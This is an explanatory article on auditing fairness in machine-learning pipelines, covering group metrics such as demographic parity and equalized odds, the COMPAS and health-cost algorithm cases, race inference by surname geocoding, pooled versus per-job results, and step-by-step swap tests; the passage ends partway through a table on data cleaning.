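# Auditing fairness in machine-learning pipelines

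## What a pipeline is and what a fairness audit measures

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a model, puts the model to use and keeps it running. Organisations use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. A fairness audit measures whether the results differ between groups of people, usually defined by a protected attribute such as sex or race. The audit produces numbers, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. Deciding whether a gap is wrong requires a separate judgement, which in some fields is partly legal.

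### A loan model, step by step

The textbook chapter *Fairness* uses the running example of a bank that wants a model to help decide mortgage applications. The bank starts by collecting data on past applications, including each applicant's income and debts, the value of the home, and the outcome of the loan. This record is incomplete because the bank knows whether applicants repaid only if it lent to them. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates and deciding how to handle missing values. If they delete every applicant without a credit history, and more people in one group lack one, that group loses more applicants from the data before the model is trained.

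Labelling means deciding what counts as the right answer for each past case. Even a label like "repaid" needs a definition. In a large study of credit scores, the US Federal Reserve counted people as bad outcomes if they fell 90 days behind on even one account. A bank that used its loan officers' past decisions as labels would train the model to copy those officers, including their prejudices. Feature building then turns the records into inputs for the model, such as the ratio of debt to income. Leaving race out at this step does little to remove its influence, since an address can stand in for it.

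In training, an algorithm fits a model to the labelled cases. The model usually produces a score, here an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank approves everyone above some threshold. In evaluation, the engineers test the model on applications they held back from training. Release puts the model into the bank's live system, monitoring tracks its inputs and decisions from then on, and retraining repeats the earlier steps on newer data. Because the new repayment records cover only loans approved using the old model, a mistake against one group can carry over into the next model.

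*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) adds two more steps at the start of the pipeline: asking whether a model can do the job at all, and turning a vague aim such as "creditworthiness" into something a model can predict.

### MLOps and continuous integration

Engineers can run all these steps by hand, and usually do at the start of a project. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of automating, versioning, testing and monitoring the pipeline. It borrows from ordinary software development, where teams rely on continuous integration. Whenever a programmer changes the code, a server rebuilds the program and runs tests, and a failed test alerts the team before the change reaches users. If the tests pass, continuous delivery then puts the new version into service.

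The practitioners' guide *MLOps Principles* extends both ideas to models. Integration covers tests of data and models as well as code, and "continuous training" refits the model on a schedule or when new data arrive. At the bank, a new month of repayment records could automatically trigger training, testing and release. The guide lists fairness among the tests a model should face, but it recommends only collecting more data on under-represented groups and checking whether inputs correlate with protected categories, neither of which measures differences in decisions between groups.

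Pipelines are often less automated than practitioners recommend. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, collects recommendations to treat training as an automated build job and to include model quality checks in the integration process. Yet *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026) found only 24 open-source projects that run an MLOps framework as a step in their automated GitHub workflows. Companies may do this more often in their private code, but some teams may still have to build automated checks before they can add a fairness test to them.

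### The measurements

In the loan case, write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and A for the applicant's group. Four rates, each computed separately for every group a, carry most of the subject:

- Base rate: p = P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of the group who would repay.
- Positive rate, or selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), the share the bank approves.
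- True positive rate: TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the share approved among those who would repay.
- False positive rate: FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the share approved among those who would not.

When repayment is the positive outcome, a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away is a false negative, and the false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that models of loan risk commonly treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. It therefore helps to check which outcome an audit treats as positive.

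The demographic parity difference (DPD) compares positive rates and ignores who would have repaid. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source Python library, defines it for any number of groups:

DPD = highest positive rate − lowest positive rate

The disparate impact ratio uses the same two numbers:

disparate impact ratio = lowest positive rate ÷ highest positive rate

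People often compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold taken from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation. Fairlearn's maintainers object to this, arguing that the rule isn't valid outside that setting and that even within it, a ratio below 0.8 is only preliminary evidence of discrimination.

The equalized odds difference (EOD) looks at errors instead. Take the gap between the highest and lowest TPR across groups, do the same for FPR, and keep the larger:

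EOD = max(TPR gap, FPR gap)

A small example in the Fairlearn documentation has 18 people in three groups. The DPD is 0.25, the demographic parity ratio is 0.67 and the EOD is 1.0, the worst possible value. The EOD is so high because one group contains only one person whose true outcome is negative. The model happens to classify that person correctly, so the group's FPR is 0, while another group's is 1. EOD splits each group by true outcome, so a group can be large enough for DPD but too small for EOD.

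Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. A score R is calibrated within groups if, for every score value r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

So in every group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness step, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibrated scores therefore don't prove that a vendor has worked on fairness.

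### How positive rates depend on base rates

DPD and EOD are tied together by a piece of arithmetic. Every approved applicant in a group either would repay or would not, so the group's positive rate is the sum of two parts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) + P(Y = 0 | A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

In the shorter notation:

positive rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

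Now suppose that two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR but different base rates, p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger. Subtract one positive rate from the other and collect terms. For a model that approves good risks more often than bad ones, what remains is

DPD = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the figures are these:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
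|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Out of 1,000 applicants in group 2, 300 would repay, and the bank approves 240 of them. It also approves 140 of the 700 who would not repay, for a total of 380 approvals. EOD is 0, the best possible value, and DPD is 0.12. The disparate impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold, so the model passes the EOD test and fails the disparate impact test on the same data.

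The formula also shows that DPD depends on who applies as well as on the model. If group 2's base rate rose to 0.4 and the error rates stayed the same, DPD would halve to 0.06 with no change to the model. A change in DPD on live decisions may therefore come from a change in applicants. A DPD of 0 can also hide unequal errors. The bank could raise group 2's approvals to 50% by lowering its threshold for that group until TPR was 0.90 and FPR about 0.33. DPD would fall to 0, but EOD would rise from 0 to 0.13.

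### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ, equal error rates produce unequal approval rates. Approved applicants in the group with the lower base rate are also less likely to repay (63% against 80% in the table). In this case, a bank can equalise approval rates, error rates, or how reliably its decisions predict repayment, but with an informative and imperfect model it can fully equalise only one of the three.

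Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and average scores to be equal across groups both for people who are truly positive and for people who are truly negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases.

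The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. "Positive" here means high risk. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right and had to be. With PPV for the share of positive predictions that prove correct,

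FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the equation, if PPV and TPR are equal for both groups, these base rates make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Changing the score cannot remove this difference while PPV and TPR remain equal, although one can still ask whether recorded reoffending is a fair thing to predict.

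Lending shows the same pattern. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan used Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people to set credit score thresholds under several rules, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. When acceptance rates were equal across groups, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers.

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates described in the impossibility results applies only when both refer to the same output. A bank could in principle keep a calibrated score and still equalise the error rates of its decisions by setting a different threshold for each group. In US lending, this may conflict with restrictions on using race or sex in the decision at all.

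### From toolkits to pipelines

Many ready-made software tools for these measurements appeared around 2018. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, released IBM's toolkit of that name with over 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. These algorithms change the data, training or thresholds and are meant to shrink a measured gap. Fairlearn began at Microsoft the same year and has had independent governance since 2021. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, describe its core function, which takes the true outcomes, the model's predictions and a column of group labels, and returns any chosen metric for each group. They also say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, and that sometimes the right course is not to deploy it.

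The two libraries' metrics are not interchangeable, so an auditor has to compare formulas before comparing results across tools. Bellamy and colleagues define "average odds difference" as the mean of the TPR and FPR differences, so gaps of +0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other average to zero, while EOD would be 0.1. Their "equal opportunity difference" covers only TPR.

A toolkit report describes one trained model on one dataset at the time the toolkit was run. An audit of the consumer lender Upstart shows how quickly such results can become outdated. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model for racial discrimination. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then tried many combinations of input features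 in search of a less discriminatory model. They found a candidate that performed somewhat less well, but Upstart had already updated its model by the time they finished.

A gap measured at the end of the pipeline is also little help in finding where it arose. Black and colleagues argue that fixes applied to a finished model often achieve little in practice and can even widen the gap they target, because the cause may lie in the label or the sample. But tracing the cause is hard. They gave 37 graduate students with some training in machine learning a lecture on the pipeline and half an hour to explain a harm in a field of their choice. The team working on finance attributed lending disparities to the "biases of developers". Black and colleagues concede that there are few usable methods for the approach they favour, so their case rests more on reasoning and examples than on measured results.

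Engineers proposed making the measurement a routine part of the pipeline. *Fairness* recommends measuring fairness during continuous integration, requiring an audit before each release, and monitoring it in production. A release gate can then stop a model whose gap exceeds a set limit. Tools such as the one Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built in *FairMon* (2026) can raise an alert when the gap in live decisions exceeds a limit.

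### Internal checks and independent audits

All of these are internal checks. The organisation that builds the model writes the test, picks the metric and the data, sets the limit and decides what happens if the model fails. This has advantages, since the team has full access, can test every version and can hold back a release, but the same people can also loosen the limit when a deadline is near.

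In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the release makes those choices. Auditors' access varies widely. Relman Colfax worked under an agreement with the lender, while ProPublica had no such agreement and relied on public records from one county. Outside auditors are slower and usually see only one version of the model. Companies also use the word "audit" for in-depth reviews by their own staff, so a reader of audit results needs to find out who chose the metric. That choice decided the result in the COMPAS case. If Northpointe had run an automated check for predictive parity on the Broward County data, at the cutoff ProPublica used, the tool would have passed every time.

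## Deciding what to measure, for which groups and against what limit

The COMPAS dispute was about which metric to use. Before a team automates a fairness check, it has to choose a metric and decide which harm to check for, what the model should predict, which groups to compare, whether to pool results across jobs or branches, how large a gap to tolerate, and how many people a group needs for its figures to count. The later choices depend on the earlier ones, so a strict limit on the gap does not help if the model predicts the wrong thing.

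### The harm and the prediction target

Describing the harm means saying who loses what, and through which decision. The usual concern is that a model will wrongly deny people something they want, such as a loan or extra medical care, or wrongly select them for a burden, such as a fraud investigation. Ragnedda and Ruiu's (2026) opinion piece, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, adds harms that error rates don't measure, such as the delay and paperwork that a cheaper system can shift onto applicants.

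The target is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and it often stands in for something harder to measure. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, as a proxy for need.

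At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Yet Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

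Checking the scores against costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the scores were close to calibrated for cost. Comparing error rates in predicting high costs would also have missed the problem. Suppose each group has 100 seriously ill patients, that 80 of the ill white patients and 50 of the ill Black patients have high costs, and that nobody else does. A model that picks out exactly the high-cost patients has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so the EOD is 0. But it finds 80% of the ill white patients and only 50% of the ill Black patients. The other 50 ill Black patients count as correct rejections because their costs were low.

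Demographic parity would have misidentified which group the algorithm disadvantaged. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the selection rate for white patients was about 0.63 times the rate for Black patients. A four-fifths test would have flagged the algorithm as unfair to white patients.

The most quoted result of the study is that fixing the problem would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu, among others, present this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. It actually comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They also trained new models on different targets, with smaller effects:

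| Training target | Black share of patients at or above the 97th percentile | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but made the model less accurate at predicting costs. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and using a target that combined health and cost reduced that excess to 7,758. These results come from stored records, so they show whom a new model would select but not whether patients would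 become healthier.

Cost was an attractive target because insurers record it for everyone, it is easy to measure, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Chronic conditions are a closer measure of need, but they are recorded only if a doctor has diagnosed them. No metric can settle such a choice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question for reviewers about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. Like Obermeyer and colleagues, a team can also measure the gap against a second outcome that the model was not trained to predict.

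### The metric

Selection rates, which underlie DPD and the disparate impact ratio, require only decisions and group labels. A team can compute them on the day of release, and prejudice in the recorded outcomes does not affect the calculation. Sometimes they are the only measure available, as when an employer cannot learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, which is usually the case. However, selection rates ignore real differences in need or qualification, as the health-care case shows.

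EOD makes sense when the team trusts the recorded outcome and, unlike the bank, has it for people it rejected as well as those it accepted. Kusner and Loftus (2020) raise a further problem in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some disabled borrowers will default as a result, and a model can have equal true positive rates and still pass that disadvantage on. If the team is worried about only one kind of error, the gap in TPR or FPR alone is easier to interpret than EOD.

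Calibration suits a score that ranks people for a fixed number of places, because it tests whether the same score corresponds to the same level of need in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues chose it for that reason, and they found bias in the score once they compared it with patients' health.

A team can record all of these, but it should decide in advance which one can stop a release. Otherwise someone will be tempted to pick the metric that the model passes.

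### The groups

The law often lists protected attributes, and the feared harm may suggest others, but the team still has to decide who belongs in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues compared everyone who identified as Black with people who identified only as white. This gave a clear contrast, but they acknowledge that it ruled out any study of mixed identities.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss disparities between groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and a tool selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. It has selected half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so the demographic parity difference (DPD) is 0 by race and 0 by sex, but it is 0.2 across the four combined groups.

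Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups, some of which may contain only a handful of people. So many comparisons will also produce some large gaps by chance. A workable compromise is to base the pass or fail decision on single attributes and a few combinations chosen beforehand for a stated reason, and to report the other results for review.

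### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people which groups they belong to is the most direct method, and it lets them describe themselves. But many don't answer or are never asked. Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, has no record of race for about 60% of applicants or of gender for 52%, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect such data. If people who expect discrimination are less likely to answer, the gap between groups among those who did answer may differ from the gap among everyone.

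When nobody has asked, analysts in the United States often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then updates them using where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

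Suppose that 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are white, and that an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

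BISG makes many mistakes about individuals. Surnames identify many Hispanic and Asian Americans fairly well, but Black and white Americans share a lot of surnames, so BISG has to rely mostly on the address to tell them apart. A surname taken at marriage can also cause errors. How these errors distort the measured gap between groups matters more for an audit, and that depends on how the analyst uses the probabilities.

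One option is to count each person fractionally, so that the applicant above adds 0.67 to the Black total. This can hide a gap completely. If everyone in the data has a 50% probability of being Black, and the bank approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, the weighted approval rate is 50% for both groups and the gap of 0.2 disappears. The method can detect differences between surnames and between places, but not between Black and white people who share both. The other option is to keep only people whose race seems nearly certain. The people to whom BISG assigns a high probability of being Black mostly live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, and their incomes and credit records may differ from those of other Black applicants, so the measured gap may be too large or too small.

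An outside body can hold the protected attributes instead of the bank. The bank sends it the decisions and gets back approval rates by group, without learning anyone's race. That addresses the privacy problem, but the outside body still has to get its data from self-reports or inference, which have the same errors as before. It must also withhold or blur the results for very small groups, because those results could reveal individuals.

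Without group data, a team can't compute any of the metrics. Leaving race out of the model's inputs is no substitute, since the health-care algorithm left it out and was still biased. The team can still test the model with pairs of made-up applications that differ only in, say, the name. Kusner and Loftus describe such experiments and warn that they can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. Some US employers may soon hold less group data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that on 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category.

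### Pooled or separate results

Suppose a hiring tool screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each job:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.2 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.2 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |

The pooled figure is correct, but it doesn't show the disadvantage that group B applicants face for the first job. Each job on its own has a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

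Bommasani, Bana and colleagues looked for this effect in real decisions. Their *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role to determine whether to recommend the applicant. Employers usually reject applicants the model does not recommend.

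Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 limit. (The study's table of results gives 0.84 for Black applicants, which also passes.) The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio fell below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all Black applicants' applications, and the corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 15%. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more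 applications would have gone forward.

Bana told Dunham (2026), in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. Such reversals seem to explain only part of the effect, since white applicants faced adverse impact in just 0.5% of the positions tested. Much of it probably comes from dilution, with positions that have small gaps or none outweighing those with large ones.

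Pymetrics already aimed to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had constraints against adverse impact during training. So a check during training does not guarantee a small gap among the people who later apply. Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about the legal implications because they could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also had data from only one vendor, whose games differ from the more familiar screening of CVs.

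Comparing only final outcomes can also miss large gaps at individual stages of a process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, reports that a comparison of how many registered women and men were hired would have found no discrimination. Following candidates through each stage revealed five disparities, which arose from the mix of vacancies, analysts' choice of keywords, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' selections. The paper argues that overall and stage-by-stage results usually differ in this way, but one agency is weak evidence for that.

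Pooling gives larger samples and can reveal a small gap that runs through hundreds of jobs but is undetectable in any one of them. But it shouldn't be the only test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and they criticise New York City's guidance on its hiring-audit law because the worked example appears to merge data across positions and employers. Broad categories are not enough either. When Bommasani's team pooled positions by occupation, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

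### The tolerated gap

The 0.8 limit began as a rule of thumb chosen by an advisory panel in California in the early 1970s. In 1978 it entered the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* lists the four federal bodies that adopted the Guidelines: the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission. An employer whose ratio fell below 0.8 could still defend a selection test by showing that the test was job-related.

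Even in hiring, the four-fifths rule is losing official support. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The following month, the government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted on 8 December to rescind the Guidelines, although employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had said that rescinding the Guidelines would not change how other agencies apply them.

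Limits of 0.05 or 0.1 on DPD or EOD have no comparable legal history. The online demonstration of IBM's AI Fairness 360 treats differences between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, which may have helped to spread the 0.1 limit. The 0.05 limit resembles the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance, but that threshold concerns how easily chance could explain a result, not how large a gap is acceptable. Both limits are conventions, and a team that adopts one should be able to explain why it suits the decision being audited.

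Limits on differences and on ratios can also disagree, because the same difference means more when few people are selected:

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 15% and 5% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the four-fifths threshold to two real datasets from outside hiring, one on incomes and one on COMPAS scores. On the income data, the difference by race is 0.087 and the ratio is 0.386, so the model would meet a limit of 0.1 on the difference but fall far short of the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

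A more defensible way to set a limit is to base it on the harm the gap would cause. If 10,000 people from a group apply each year, a gap of 0.05 in approval rates means 500 fewer approvals than at the other group's rate, and the team can decide whether it would be willing to justify that number in public. It can also compare the gap with the gap in the process the model replaces, or in other models with similar accuracy. If an equally accurate model has a gap of 0.02, a limit of 0.1 is hard to defend. The team should write down the limit and the reasons for it before seeing any results.

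### The smallest group to test

Small groups can show large gaps by chance, so a check needs a minimum sample size. Following EEOC guidance, Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. For Black applicants, that left 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect their figures to understate total adverse impact because any in the excluded positions was not counted.

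They also required a z statistic of at least 1.96, which would rarely arise by chance if the two groups had the same underlying selection rate. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with s as the rate for both groups together,

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If 60 of 100 people are selected from one group and 40 of 100 from the other, the z statistic for the difference in selection rates is 2.8. If 9 of 15 and 6 of 15 are selected, each group's rate is unchanged but z is only 1.1. A minimum of 30 people therefore removes the least reliable comparisons but doesn't ensure that a test can detect a serious gap.

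The minimum group size should apply only to the people the metric counts, which for the true positive rate (TPR) are those whose true outcome is positive. If there are too few, the team can combine several months of decisions or merge similar groups, though merging could hide a difference between them. The check should report "too few to test" as a separate result, because showing a pass after skipping small groups will mislead readers.

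## Testing each component and the system as a whole

Once a team has chosen its metric, groups and limit, it can test the pipeline's final decisions. To find out which step produced a gap, the team has to change one step while keeping the others fixed. Whether it can do this depends on how the engineers built the pipeline.

### Separate steps with fixed interfaces

Many pipelines begin as one long script in which cleaning, feature building and training share variables, so a change to one step can alter the others without anyone noticing. In a modular pipeline, each step is a separate piece of code that engineers can replace without touching the rest. Each step has a fixed interface, which is an agreed format for its inputs and outputs. At the bank, the cleaning step might receive a table with one row per applicant and have to return the same columns with no blanks. The training step takes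 features and labels and returns a model. The auditing step takes decisions, outcomes and group labels and returns the gaps between groups.

Every applicant needs an identifier that persists through every step, so that the auditing step can attach group labels the model never sees. Mitigation should be a separate step so that the team can switch it off and measure the gap without it. Its position in the pipeline also matters. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) reports an experiment in which selection rates on one dataset were less equal when mitigation ran before cleaning than when it ran last, probably because mitigation balances the groups in the data it receives and cleaning then deletes records, which upsets the balance.

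Researchers first built such designs to compare mitigation methods. *FairPrep* (2019) describes a framework that evaluates these methods together with data cleaning, feature scaling and model tuning. Most studies at the time looked only at the trained model. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a newer framework, also called FairPrep, for comparing methods that change the data before training.

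### Swapping one step

Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, set out a way to measure what a single step does to the gap between groups. With small additions, an auditor can follow it like this:

1. Fix the training and test applicants, the random seeds, the metric, the groups and the approval threshold.
2. Run the existing pipeline and store its decision on every test applicant.
3. Remove one step, or replace it if the pipeline can't run without it. Biswas and Rajan could not remove the steps that turn categories into numbers, so they compared each with one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own yes-or-no column.
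4. Retrain the model and rerun every later step.
5. Compare the two decisions on each applicant, and calculate how far each group's selection rate moved.
6. Repeat with new random splits of the data, to see whether the shift is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Biswas and Rajan ran each comparison ten times.

For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂, the result is

shift = (s₁ − s₂ with the step) − (s₁ − s₂ without the step)

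The auditor should keep the sign of each gap. If a swap moves the gap from +0.05 to −0.05, the DPD stays at 0.05 even though the other group is now ahead.

Biswas and Rajan give the example of a pipeline that predicts credit risk from the records of 1,000 German borrowers. It has two preparation steps, one that compresses the features into a few combined ones and one that selects the most predictive features. Women's rate of "good credit" predictions was 0.5 percentage points above men's with both steps and 11.7 points below with neither. Biswas and Rajan then removed only feature selection and compared the decisions. They found that this step had moved 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good credit to bad, which favours women by about 2.5 points. They conclude that feature selection offset a bias against women elsewhere in the pipeline.

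The direction is plausible, but 2.5 points is only about a fifth of the 12.2-point difference between having both steps and having neither. Biswas and Rajan report that compression alone did not cause the change either, so much of it may come from the two steps together. They also tested on only 300 people, 30% of the data, so fewer than a dozen changed category.

Relman Colfax searched for a less discriminatory version of Upstart's lending model by repeatedly changing one component, the choice of features. The investigators used race to compare the finished models but not to build them. Black and colleagues think this carries less legal risk than mitigation methods that use race in training or in setting thresholds. They also suspect that searching only one component was slow and missed better models.

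### When two changes interact

Swapping one step at a time can give the wrong answer if a step's effect depends on another step. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) tested this by running all 61,440 combinations of nine design choices for a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. The choices included which features to drop, how to group ages, which type of model to train and where to put the cutoff. The EOD by race covered its whole possible range, from 0 to 1.

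They then calculated how much of the variation in EOD each choice explained. How they split the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5%, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for another 31.3%. A cutoff that singled out 10% of people gave the worst average EOD when they split the data so that both parts had the same share of insured people, but the best average with every other way of splitting. An auditor who tested the cutoff under only one kind of split might therefore have drawn a firm but backwards conclusion about it.

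Very small groups probably contributed to the extreme EODs, since the smallest of the nine racial categories made up only 0.01% of the training data. A team with fewer groups and a minimum group size would likely see less variation, but it should still test pairs of steps that it suspects interact. It doesn't need to run every combination. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their runs, about 600, their estimates of how much each choice mattered correlated at 0.996 with those from the full set.

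The second experiment kept the models fixed and changed only the audit, evaluating each model in 28 ways, for example by merging all minority groups into one, leaving out small groups, or using only residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the EOD varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. The audit therefore has to stay the same throughout a swap test, and preferably the people who build the model should not be able to edit the audit.

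### What data preparation does to the gaps

Biswas and Rajan measured how 69 data preparation steps affected fairness in 37 pipelines, 32 of them from Kaggle, a site where people share data and code. Steps that balance the data by adding or deleting records changed the gaps between groups most. Rescaling numbers usually had little effect, though the same rescaling step favoured opposite groups in two credit pipelines that used different types of model. In data on Titanic passengers, extracting titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from names created a large gap between men and women, as expected, because these titles reveal sex. Deleting the records of passengers with missing values also introduced bias, and filling in the missing values seemed fairer. That last finding comes from only a few pipelines and a dataset of 891 people.

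A much larger experiment complicated it. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, expanded a conference paper from the year before and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets. For missing values, they compared deleting incomplete records from the training data with filling in the blanks, a practice called imputation. They kept incomplete records in the test data both times, because a live system can't delete an applicant. The table gives the share of settings in which imputation significantly widened or narrowed the gap:

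| Groups defined by | Gap in | Widened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | Selection rate | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| One attribute | True positive rate | 37.0% | 14.8% |
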